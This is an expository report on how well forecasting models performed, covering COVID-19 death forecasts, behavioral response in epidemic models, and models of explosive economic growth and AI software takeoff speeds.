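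If the curve of daily deaths is symmetrical, half of all deaths come before the peak. In mid-April 2020 about 30,000 Americans had died and daily deaths seemed to be at their peak, so the model put the final toll near 60,000. But people were locking down at different times and to different degrees, and daily deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen. If daily deaths double every three days on the way up and halve every 30 days on the way down, ten times as many people die after the peak as before it.

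The Institute also gave ranges that were far too narrow. Roman Marchant and his colleagues compared its early next-day forecasts with the deaths each state recorded. A 95 percent interval should miss the actual number 5 percent of the time, but the Institute's missed it in as many as 70 percent of states. Later intervals contained the actual number more often, mainly because the Institute had widened them.

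These forecasts mattered because the White House used them. NDTV's *The 27-Year-Old MIT Grad Who Became A Covid Data Superstar* (2021) reports that Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, said in April 2020 that the U.S. death toll looked more like 60,000 than the 100,000 to 200,000 he had expected. President Trump cited the same figure as a sign that the fight would soon be over.

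In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Modeling the Spread of COVID-19 Is So Damn Hard*, Theo Vos of the Institute defends the model by noting that its documentation clearly stated the assumption that distancing would work as well in the United States as elsewhere. It did, but a forecast's assumptions also need to be likely. The model had also correctly predicted, when only a few thousand people had died, that deaths would rise to about 50,000 over four weeks. In early May the Institute added a model with susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups, and its forecast of deaths by early August nearly doubled to 134,475.

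Curve fits do better over short periods. Kriston (2020), who works in medical psychology, tested an S-shaped curve on 251 countries and regions in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, using data up to the end of March. Its accuracy was very high in nearly all of them after two weeks but weaker after two months. *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases allow accurate 2-week predictions of COVID-19* describes a Gompertz curve, in which the growth rate falls by the same percentage each day. Its errors one and two weeks ahead were smaller than those of the average competing model. Behavior and policy usually change little over a week or two, so leaving out the mechanism of spread reduces accuracy less.

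### Youyang Gu

Youyang Gu, a 26-year-old with a master's degree in computer science from MIT, had written algorithms for high-frequency trading but had no training in epidemiology. He thought the Institute's forecast that deaths would soon reach zero was impossible, and in April 2020 he built his own model in about a week. The only epidemic data he used were daily deaths, which he considered the most reliable figures.

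Gu's model simulated the epidemic with the usual susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups. He took the incubation and infectious periods from specialists' estimates. His program then tried many combinations of values for the other parameters, such as the reproduction number before and after lockdown, and kept the set that best reproduced the recorded deaths. He also assumed that transmission would rise somewhat when states reopened. Although Gu was an outsider, he used the epidemiologists' own mechanism. His main addition was to check every change against data that the program had not yet used.

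The table compares forecasts of total American deaths with the outcomes, which I have rounded in most cases.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Weeks ahead | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute | mid-April 2020 | 60,000 by August | 16 | 158,000 |
| Gu | late April | 80,000 by 9 May | 2 | 79,926 |
| The Institute | 4 May | 134,475 by early August | 13 | 158,000 |
| Levitt | 25 July | under 170,000 by 25 August | 4 | 178,000 |
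| Combined forecast | 4 August | 181,000 by 29 August | 4 | 183,000 |
| The Institute | 6 August | 295,011 by 1 December | 17 | 270,000 |
| Combined forecast | early September | 200,000–211,000 by 26 September | 3 | 204,000 |
| Gu | early October | 231,000 by 1 November | 4 | 230,995 |

The combined forecasts, which average many teams' models, come from UMass Amherst (2020) and the CDC (2020), and the Institute's last forecast comes from IHME (2020). Gu's forecasts are very close, partly by luck, since the ranges he gave were much wider than his errors. They were also easier to get right because they cover only a few weeks, and most people who die in the next two weeks are already infected. The Institute's error in April is a fairer test, because Gu foresaw from the same data that deaths would continue at 1,000 or more a day and that a second wave would follow reopening.

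Christopher Murray, the Institute's director, told NDTV that Gu's model predicted the epidemic would go away in the winter because it could not pick up the virus's seasonality. Gu declined to respond. He had stopped forecasting deaths that autumn, before the winter wave, so nobody can know how he would have adjusted the model. Murray also claimed that the Institute was the only group that had been consistently right since its early mistake. Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts who scored all the models, called the Institute's later work reasonable but not among the best, and ranked Gu's model consistently near the top.

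### The forecast hubs

Reich's laboratory and the CDC launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Anyone could submit forecasts each week in a standard format, and the hub archived them so that nobody could revise them afterward. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* covers 110 models from over 90 teams, with more than 92 million predictions by May 2022.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. They evaluated 28 models whose teams had submitted forecasts regularly. The teams included epidemiology departments, physicists, a consulting firm, Walmart, Google and a high school.

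The score rewards narrow ranges and penalizes ranges that miss the outcome. For a 95 percent interval, it is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose one team predicts 900 to 1,100 deaths and another predicts 700 to 1,300. If 1,000 people die, the first team scores 200 and the second 600. If 1,150 die, the first scores 200 + 40 × 50 = 2,200 and the second 600. The full score averages this over many intervals and adds the error of the middle prediction.

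The hub compared every model with a baseline that repeats last week's number, with a range based on how much the numbers had changed in the past. Among teams that forecast regularly for months, about two-thirds had models that beat this baseline. The error 20 weeks ahead was three to five times the error one week ahead.

Cases were harder to forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that most models beat the baseline overall. But while cases were rising in the winter, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed a warning, the models' 95 percent intervals contained the actual number less than half the time.

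The European hub's forecasts showed a similar difference. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, evaluated a year of forecasts for 32 countries. The combined forecast was less accurate for cases four weeks ahead than one week ahead, but about as accurate for deaths at both distances. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so case counts contain much of the information about next month's deaths, whereas next month's cases depend on infections that have not happened yet.

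### Why the combined forecast did best

In the American study, the hub's combined forecast, or ensemble, was more accurate than every model that contributed to it. In Europe, the ensemble there was more accurate than 83 percent of the models on cases and 91 percent on deaths.

The reason is partly arithmetic. If three models predict 700, 1,000 and 1,600 deaths and 1,200 people die, the models miss by 500, 200 and 400, but their average, 1,100, misses by only 100. The squared error of the average always equals the average squared error of the models minus the variance of their predictions. In this example, that is 150,000 − 140,000 = 10,000, or 100². The average's squared error therefore never exceeds the models' average squared error, and it is much smaller when the models disagree and err in opposite directions. A single model can still beat the average in a given week, but it is rarely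 the same one every week.

A single extreme forecast can distort an average. If a fourth model predicts 10,000 deaths, the average jumps to 3,325, while the median, or middle value, is 1,300. The European hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2021 for this reason, and Sherratt and colleagues found that the choice between the two mattered more than any method of giving better models more weight.

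Combining models does not correct errors that they share. If every team assumes that people will keep their distance and people stop, all the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. The advantage of combining models was also smaller in a shorter test. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covered 13 teams over ten weeks of late 2020, and the ensemble did well but did not clearly beat the individual models.

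### Scores by training and by type of model

Nobody seems to have scored the hub teams by their members' training. This would be hard, since many teams mixed epidemiologists with statisticians or physicists. Vespignani's group, for example, could count as physicists or epidemiologists. The teams were also a selected set, because the scores include outsiders who submitted forecasts every week for a year, saw the results and corrected their models, but not those who published an end date in April 2020 and lost interest.

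In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four figures for the end of the year, with ranges that should contain the answer 75 percent of the time. The experts did better than even the most numerate laypeople. But their ranges contained the right answer for an average of only 1.8 of the four questions, and they badly underestimated the pandemic. The study is evidence that expertise helps, but it compared people's guesses rather than models, and its experts included some whom this report would call outsiders.

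Comparisons by type of model have found little difference. Sherratt and colleagues later examined 47 models from the European hub. After they adjusted for how hard each forecast was, the differences between mechanistic and statistical models nearly disappeared, and models built for a single country did slightly better than those covering many.

The Institute's newer model did relatively well over longer periods in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, which Institute researchers co-wrote and which compared eight models that covered many countries. For forecasts made in July 2020, the typical error in total deaths rose from 1.8 percent after one week to 24.6 percent after twelve. Total deaths are easy to forecast a week ahead because nearly all of them have already happened. After twelve weeks, the Institute's model was off by 23.7 percent and Imperial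 College's by 98.8 percent.

### Forecasts, scenarios and specialists' errors

On 6 August 2020 the Institute published both a forecast, which is a prediction of what will happen, and a scenario, which is a calculation of what would happen under stated conditions, whether or not anyone expects them. It forecast 295,011 American deaths by December, and calculated that the total would be 228,271 if 95 percent of people wore masks. The first number can be checked directly against the actual death toll, but the second cannot, because mask-wearing never reached that level.

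Journalists often compared forecasts and scenarios as if they were competing predictions. In the spring of 2020 they contrasted the Institute's forecast of 60,000 American deaths with the roughly two million in a report by Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College. The two million figure was for a scenario in which nobody did anything about the virus. For Britain, the report gave about 510,000 deaths without any measures and about 250,000 with the partial measures then planned.

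Cates defended the report in an article for Trinity College Cambridge, arguing that many other models gave similar results and that such predictions depend on only two pieces of information. In a rough version of the calculation, Kermack and McKendrick's final-size formula gives 88 percent of people infected for a reproduction number of 2.4. If 0.9 percent of those infected die, a country of 66 million has about 520,000 deaths.

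Ferguson's group made a more consequential mistake about how fast cases were growing. According to *Epidemic interventions*, the group's model assumed that cases doubled every five days, while researchers at Manchester put the figure in Europe closer to three. Over two weeks, cases grow sevenfold at the slower rate and 25-fold at the faster one, so the group's estimate made a decision to lock down look less urgent than it was. Ackland and three colleagues later reran the Imperial program and found that it would have forecast the first wave well with a reproduction number of about 3.5. Outside modelers thus confirmed that the specialists' mechanism was sound and that one of its inputs was wrong.

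Inga Holmdahl and Caroline Buckee, epidemiologists at Harvard, defended scenarios in their 2020 article *Wrong, but Useful*, which has the same title as the earlier study of foot-and-mouth modelers. They argued that statistical forecasts suit the next few weeks, and that mechanistic models are one of the only ways to explore what could happen over months or years. In *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*, John Beddington, a former British chief scientific adviser, also recommended scenarios when many of a disease's basic numbers are unknown.

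Specialists also made unconditional forecasts that failed. In July 2021, as England lifted its restrictions, Ferguson said 100,000 cases a day were almost inevitable. Reported cases in Britain had just peaked at about 50,000 a day, and they roughly halved within three weeks. People's behavior also made outsiders' forecasts fail, most famously on the University of Illinois campus in 2020.

Scenarios can mislead without being wrong. In December 2021 British government advisers published scenarios in which deaths in England peaked at 600 to 6,000 a day during the Omicron wave if ministers added no further restrictions. Ministers added none, and deaths peaked below 300 a day. Some of the scenarios assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, although early reports from South Africa suggested that it was milder. The modelers said their task was to show ministers what might happen, not what was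 most likely. But they attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so ministers could not tell whether 6,000 deaths a day was a serious possibility or a remote one.

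## Behavioral response in epidemic models, 2020–2022

People reduce their contacts when a disease frightens them, and resume them when the danger seems past or they tire of being careful. This behavioral response is the epidemic form of reflexivity. Modelers have to guess how strong it will be, and one of the best-known wrong guesses of 2020 came from the University of Illinois.

### The University of Illinois in autumn 2020

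Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov, two physicists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, started modeling COVID-19 in March 2020. Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021) reports that their work helped prompt the university to close its campus that spring. For the autumn, Goldenfeld and the civil engineer Ahmed Elbanna led a larger group that simulated about 47,000 students and staff moving between classes, dormitories, restaurants and bars. The group expected plenty of partying, so its simulation had 7,000 students going to bars and parties on Thursdays and weekends, where an infected person talking loudly gave off almost 40 times as much virus per hour as one sitting quietly in class.

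*Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) presents the team's own calculations for its plan to test students twice a week and isolate anyone who tested positive. Infected people cause most of their infections between the fourth and sixth days. Weekly testing catches them early enough to prevent about 30 percent of those infections, and testing twice a week prevents about 55 percent. Without precautions each case would infect nearly three others, so with twice-weekly testing alone each case would still infect more than one. When masks, distancing, contact tracing and a warning app were added, the simulated reproduction number fell to 0.19.

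The group projected 500 to 700 cases by Thanksgiving, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *University of Illinois COVID-19 cases surge past official predictions* (2020). The group expected to find about 300 infected people as students arrived, and it found 288 from 12 to 23 August. But the campus had 1,754 cases by 8 September and 2,645 by 12 October. CU-CitizenAccess reported a total of 3,421 by early November, about five times the top of the projected range, with three weeks left before Thanksgiving.

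The modelers had assumed that everyone who tested positive would isolate, but some students ignored calls from the health department and went to or hosted parties knowing they were infected. Goldenfeld told Quanta Magazine that the modelers had not anticipated that students would break the law.

Small changes in behavior can greatly affect such a plan. Three hundred infected arrivals lead to about 370 cases in all if the reproduction number R is 0.19, 600 if it is 0.5 and 2,000 if it is 0.85.

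The team's simulation gave an R of 0.5 when 60 percent of students followed the rules. In October the team estimated that compliance had generally been between 50 and 70 percent, yet R on campus was often between 0.75 and 0.85, and it rose above 1 in four periods. Rule-breaking therefore may not fully explain why R was higher than predicted. Some people caught the virus off campus, and Elbanna said in The Daily Illini's *Professors highlight issues with University's COVID-19 predictions* (2020) that slow test results had contributed, though probably less than parties had.

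On 2 September the university told undergraduates to leave their rooms only for essential activities for two weeks, and threatened to suspend anyone who refused to isolate. It also tested people in the worst-hit buildings three times a week and contacted infected students faster. The share of positive tests fell from 2.86 percent on 30 August to 0.25 percent on 12 September. The peak came three days before the new rules, so they cannot explain the whole decline.

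Goldenfeld then expected 10 to 30 cases a day, but the first five days of November averaged 56. Still, nobody in the campus community went to the hospital with COVID-19 or died of it that semester. According to Deccan Herald, administrators had changed their plan from testing once a week to twice before the students came back, after the simulation showed that once was too slow.

Goldenfeld said the model was meant to find out whether the measures could work, and that nobody should have read it as a prediction of the number of cases. That would make its result a conditional claim, which Ballantyne allows outsiders to make. But NPR Illinois reports that the researchers had called their assumptions about partying "conservative" and "worst-case", so a reader would reasonably take 700 cases as close to an upper limit.

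Critics blamed the physicists for straying out of their field, and the comic strip *xkcd* made fun of them. According to Windypundit (2020), the epidemic modeler Eric Lofgren partly defended them, because they had consulted epidemiologists. One of those epidemiologists, Rebecca Lee Smith, told The Daily Illini that the team had no data on how students would socialize and that "we don't like to make up numbers". But leaving refusal to isolate out of a model amounts to assuming that no one refuses.

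Two other Illinois researchers, Eric Jakobsson and Santiago Núñez-Corrales, had forecast a peak of 1,300 to 2,800 cases early in the semester, which was much closer. They hadn't foreseen the refusals either, but Jakobsson said that they had also underestimated the university's testing, so the two errors partly canceled out. Brent Roberts, who directed the university's Center for Social and Behavioral Science, gave the clearest warning. On 16 August, as students were arriving, he wrote that planners should expect more rule-breakers than they cared to admit.

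### How fear produces a plateau

At Illinois, people were less careful than the modelers had assumed. Epidemic models of whole countries usually underestimate how careful people will be, because the basic Kermack–McKendrick model assumes that people don't change their behavior even as thousands die.

Joshua Weitz, who trained as a physicist and works in biology, changed this with three colleagues. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, divide transmission by a number that grows with deaths:

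new infections per day = βsi / (1 + (d/d_c)^n)

Here βsi is the usual Kermack–McKendrick term, d is the current number of deaths per day, and d_c is the number at which people's caution cuts transmission in half. The exponent n determines how abruptly they react.

While few people are immune, each case infects R0/(1 + (d/d_c)^n) others. If this is more than 1, deaths rise and people become more careful. If it is less than 1, deaths fall and people relax. Deaths therefore settle at the level where each case infects exactly one other:

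d = d_c(R0 − 1)^(1/n)

With an R0 of 2.5 and n equal to 1, deaths level off at 1.5d_c. In a country of ten million people where d_c is 50 deaths a day, that is about 75 a day. If 1 percent of infected people die, 7,500 people catch the disease each day. That is such a small share of the population that immunity builds up very slowly, and deaths would take about a year and a half to fall by half. In the basic model, with infections lasting six days, the same country has a single peak of nearly 4,000 deaths a day.

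People who react to deaths react late, because deaths come weeks after infections. They go on mixing while infections rise, then stay home after infections have started to fall. In the simulations by Weitz and colleagues, this delay produces waves around the plateau, and longer delays produce bigger waves. Waves can also occur without any behavioral response, as they do in the model of *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), which includes births and deaths from other causes. In that model, awareness makes the waves last longer.

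The simplest version of the Weitz model failed an early test, in which Weitz and colleagues compared deaths in 17 American states with Google's data on people's movements. In most of these states, people started going out more before deaths peaked, but in the model they do so only after deaths begin to fall. The group then added fatigue, so that people return to normal movements as total deaths mount, and lasting precautions such as masks, which make each contact safer. That version reproduced the pattern in nearly all the states. But the group added these features after seeing the data, so the match is not an out-of-sample test.

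### Choice, law and long-range forecasts

Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, measured how much of the American response was voluntary. They used phone-location records of visits to more than two million businesses in spring 2020, and compared places in the same local economy that were under different rules. Visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only about 7 of those points. Visits started falling before the orders came, fell more where more people had died, and shifted from crowded shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only a little.

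The comparison of neighboring counties is strong evidence that fear reduced shopping more than the orders did, but it doesn't show that the orders were useless. An order in one county may also alarm people in the next, and the comparison would miss that effect. The number of visits is also an imperfect measure of infection risk, since an hour in a bar spreads more virus than ten minutes in a grocery store.

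Behavioral response should matter most in long-range forecasts. Suppose one team thinks each case infects 1.1 others, another thinks 1.2, and each round of infection takes five days. Without a behavioral response, the first team would expect about 14-fold growth in cases after 20 weeks and the second about 165-fold. If people react to deaths as in the Weitz model, an error of the same size has little effect, because an R0 of 2.5 gives a plateau of 1.5d_c and an R0 of 2.6 gives 1.6d_c.

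In 2022 Hazhir Rahmandad, Ran Xu and Navid Ghaffarzadegan compared the models whose forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths the CDC had collected. At long range, models were more accurate if they both represented transmission and projected how people would react to the epidemic. The researchers then built a simple model in which perceived risk changes transmission. It forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead about as accurately as the best models in the collection.

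The result is tentative because models that include behavior may also have had better teams, and the researchers tested their own model on waves that had already happened. It still suggests that a few parameters for fear can help a model more than extensive detail about cities and age groups.

### Earlier models of behavior

Some epidemic models included behavioral response long before 2020. In 1978 the Italian mathematicians Vincenzo Capasso and Gabriella Serio published a version of the Kermack–McKendrick model in which transmission levels off as infections rise, partly because people become more cautious.

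Economists came to the subject through AIDS. In *Private Choices and Public Health* (1993), the economist Tomas Philipson and the judge Richard Posner treated unsafe sex as a choice in which people weigh pleasure against risk. As HIV spreads, the risk rises and more people protect themselves, which slows the epidemic without government action. Forecasts that leave out this response will be too high, as many forecasts of AIDS in Africa were.

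Philipson and Posner also argued that testing can backfire, because selfish people who learn that they are infected no longer have a reason to protect themselves. The Illinois plan depended on infected students giving up parties for other people's benefit. Most people are less selfish than the theory assumes. A 2005 review by Gary Marks and colleagues found that Americans who knew they had HIV were about half as likely to have unprotected sex as those who had it without knowing. But a plan that needs nearly everyone to cooperate can fail because of a selfish minority, and the university's threat of suspension gave that minority a reason to stay in.

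Epidemiologists built such models too. In 2009 Sebastian Funk and his colleagues modeled awareness as something that spreads from person to person alongside the disease. If people mix at random, awareness makes the outbreak smaller but does not change the epidemic threshold. If awareness is strongest near the cases, it can stop an outbreak, provided the disease isn't too infectious. Vespignani and three colleagues published a set of models of fear and disease in 2011.

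In September 2014, CDC modelers calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have as many as 1.4 million Ebola cases by January 2015 if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic had fewer than 30,000 reported cases. Foreign aid and safer burials helped limit it, but *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* attributes part of the gap to people changing their behavior on their own, which the models had left out.

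### The quarrel of 2020

In the spring of 2020, economists noticed that the most prominent COVID-19 models left out behavioral response, and some criticized epidemiologists rudely. In April Tyler Cowen asked on his blog, Marginal Revolution, how smart epidemiologists were and what they scored on the graduate school admissions test. He also complained that they paid too little attention to how people adapt over time. In May the economist John Cochrane posted on his blog a Kermack–McKendrick model in which people cut their contacts as infections rise, which pushes the reproduction number toward 1. Weitz's group released the first version of its paper the same month.

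Some epidemiologists were tired of newcomers by then. One objected in Newsday to insinuations that people in the field weren't smart enough to grasp key issues that economists could. Justin Lessler of Johns Hopkins told Quanta Magazine that everybody with a spreadsheet seemed to think they should make a model, and that the hard part was knowing where the assumptions could go wrong.

Some of the economists' assumptions were wrong. In March 2020, Martin Eichenbaum, Sergio Rebelo and Mathias Trabandt published a widely read model in which people shop and work less to avoid infection. Everyone in its basic version knows whether they are infected, but disease modelers had already found that COVID-19 often spreads before symptoms appear. The economists' models also tended to treat staying home as a choice. Matthew Ferrari, an epidemiologist at Penn State, pointed out that many people would be careful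 if they could but lack the means, such as a job they can do from home.

The economists were right about the missing behavior. Weitz and colleagues agreed, writing that changes in transmission driven by awareness are "typically absent" from the models behind public policy. They noted that contacts in the Imperial College model fell because of outside measures such as lockdowns and school closures. Such a model attributes every fall in cases to government measures, even if people had already started to stay home. Economists did not always include behavior either. Philipson was acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers in May 2020, when it published the cubic curve that showed deaths falling to zero. The curve included neither transmission nor behavior.

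### Why the parameters are unknown in advance

Specialists had known about behavioral response for decades, and a one-line equation can describe it, but d_c is hard to estimate. Weitz and colleagues simulated values from 5 to 500 deaths a day in a population of ten million, and the plateau varied a hundredfold across that range. Early data can't narrow the range, because the curves are almost identical until deaths approach d_c. When deaths are at 5 percent of d_c and n is 1, caution reduces transmission by less than 5 percent, which is far too little to detect in the unreliable case counts of an epidemic's first weeks.

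A modeler can estimate d_c once a first wave has leveled off, but a plateau can have other causes. *Plateaus, rebounds and the effects of individual behaviours in epidemics* produces plateaus in a model where some people take more risks than others and everyone's behavior drifts at random, without anyone reacting to deaths. Both explanations may fit the same death curve, but they imply different outcomes if the government tells people the danger has passed.

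The value of d_c also changes over time. Americans stayed home in the spring of 2020, when about 2,000 people a day were dying, but gradually went out more in the following months, even as deaths rose past 3,000 a day that winter. Some had masks by then, some had lost patience, and some could no longer afford to stay home. A modeler who had measured the response perfectly in April would have expected far more caution in December than there was.

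## Models of explosive growth and AI takeoff, 2019–2026

World population left von Foerster's curve because people chose to have fewer children. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in his Slate Star Codex post *1960* (2019) that this choice had also stopped the world economy from accelerating. He credited most of the post's good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher trained in computer science.

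For thousands of years, the world economy took less and less time to double, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. The trend stopped around 1960. Alexander argued that more people had produced more ideas, which produced more food and so more people. Machines then replaced much human labor, but "tractors can't invent things", so extra wealth no longer produced many more inventors. AI could restore the loop if money could buy AI researchers as it once fed human ones. Alexander told a reader that AI tools for human scientists would probably not be enough, because even if one AI doubled a scientist's progress, a second wouldn't triple it.

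### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, who has a mathematics degree, turned this history into a statistical model while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research and is now called Coefficient Giving. In Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year), to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Without its random part, the model is roughly

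dY/dt = bY^(1 + s)

where Y is world output and b and s are constants. This is von Foerster's equation with output in place of population. In Roodman's fit, growth doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, so s is about 0.55.

Roodman added chance with the kind of mathematics that Black, Scholes and Merton had used for share prices, so a plague or an early invention affects all later output. In the median of 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, output became infinite in 1527. When he started from 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

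He then tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and simulating the next value. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would have been spread evenly. The model therefore misses both the speed of the Industrial Revolution and the recent steadiness of growth.

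Roodman's model overestimates recent growth, which has a large effect on its forecast. His colleague Tom Davidson calculated that the model, though fitted to data through 2019, put growth in 2020 at about 7 percent, about twice the world economy's recent growth rate. The model's median date for 30 percent growth was 2043. When Davidson forced it to start from 3.5 percent growth, the date moved to about 2075. When he started it from 2 percent, the rate in rich countries, the date moved to 2110 or later.

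Roodman defended his equation against the charge that it was just a curve fit, like the first COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. He pointed out that it is a special case of the standard growth models that economists teach. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. Investing four times as much in the next round triples each input, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold. In the round after that, it rises 49-fold.

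Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for the standard growth model, avoided this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Roodman instead let the economy invest output in technology. When he also let growth use up natural resources, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He acknowledged that the model holds fixed the numbers that people would change in response to events. In the abstract of his paper, he concludes that the human system is unstable, which is a weaker claim than a forecast for 2047.

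### Davidson's report and the economists

Davidson, who has a master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford, defined explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) as more than 30 percent a year, fast enough to double world output about every 2.6 years. He argued that Roodman's model failed after 1900 because its feedback loop had broken. Since about 1880, people in rich countries have turned extra output into higher incomes instead of more children. If AI could replace people in research and production, more output would again mean more researchers, and growth could accelerate.

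Part of his historical evidence came from Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on population, which compared five regions isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE. The ranking of their technology in 1500 exactly matched the ranking of their starting populations, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But Davidson noted other possible explanations, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals to domesticate. He also noted that most papers on long-run growth attribute the acceleration to a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution, which gives less reason to expect another.

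Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more. He estimated a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough for this, and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. He also gave at least a 25 percent chance that growth would slow until the world economy took about 50 years to double.

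Davidson sent drafts to economists, including growth specialists. One of them, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, thought 30 percent growth "very unlikely". Davidson had argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, and might do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends on which ancient rate one picks. If growth was once 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same argument would make 300 percent growth possible. The rise is about three percentage points from either starting rate.

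Jones also pointed out that at 30 percent annual growth, income would rise a thousandfold in a little over 25 years, while American income today is only about 100 times what people need to avoid starvation. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 percent growth in the same way. He added that some people already consume $1 million a year, about 100 times the world's average income, and that raising everyone to that level would take about 18 years of 30 percent growth and require no unfamiliar products.

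Another economist who reviewed the report compared extrapolating economic growth from history to extrapolating his daughter's weight. She tripled in weight in her first year, and at that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. Biology explains why she didn't, and he thought growth theory was similarly a better guide to the economy than past trends. He put the chance of explosive growth at about 20 percent for productivity but close to zero for output, partly because people that productive would choose to work less.

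Not all economists agree with the reviewers. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI gave a 65 percent chance of explosive growth once AI automates most tasks, and the economist Matt Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent. In the most recent survey of long-run growth forecasts that Davidson found, every expert gave a 90 percent chance that growth per person would average under 5 percent a year to 2100. But nobody asked them about advanced AI, and on average they rated their own expertise 6 out of 10.

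### The software feedback equation

AI could accelerate its own development well before it changed the whole economy. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from the same computers. Growth economists would describe its improvement as

growth rate of A = cR^λ A^(−β)

where R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as software gets better.

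With human researchers, R depends on hiring. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so R is proportional to A. Then

growth rate of A = cA^s, where s = λ − β

Solving this equation shows that software takes a time T to double from a level A, where

T = (1 − 2^(−s)) / (scA^s)

Starting from 2A instead multiplies this time by 2^(−s). If s is 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes time T, infinitely many doublings take a total of T(1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …) = T/(1 − 0.87), which is 7.7T using the unrounded ratio.

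If the first doubling takes six months, then for s = 0.2 software is a thousand times better after 35 months, and the formula gives infinite improvement after 46 months. For s = 0, growth is exponential, and a thousandfold improvement takes five years. For s = −0.2, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes about ten years. Real software would reach some limit, so a positive s describes a burst of progress whose size depends on how far away that limit is.

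### Estimating s

No AI has yet taken over all AI research, so modelers estimate s from years when people did the research. They usually estimate the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to software research. When research effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows r times as fast. If r is above 1, s is positive and automated research accelerates.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubled every 12 months over the same period, r is 12/8, or 1.5, which implies acceleration. But the uncertainty in the software estimate alone gives r a range of 0.86 to 2.4, and progress slows down if r is below 1. Research effort is also hard to measure, because it combines people of different ability with the computers they use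 for experiments.

Knowing r does not determine s either, since s = λ(1 − 1/r). If r is 1.5, s is 0.2 when λ is 0.6 and 0.1 when λ is 0.3. Infinitely many doublings take 7.7 times as long as the first doubling when s is 0.2, and 15 times as long when s is 0.1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the process using ranges of values for r, the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to software's limits and the loss from adding parallel researchers. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

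These probabilities are based on weak data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds a substantial chance that r exceeds 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but it regards the data as weak and the models as misspecified, and recommends targeted experiments. An AI company could run one, much as Perelson and Ho did with HIV, by deliberately varying the number of researchers or computers on a project and measuring the results.

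### Davidson's compute-centric model and GATE

Davidson's 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Its main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of its software. Davidson guessed that automating all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20 percent.

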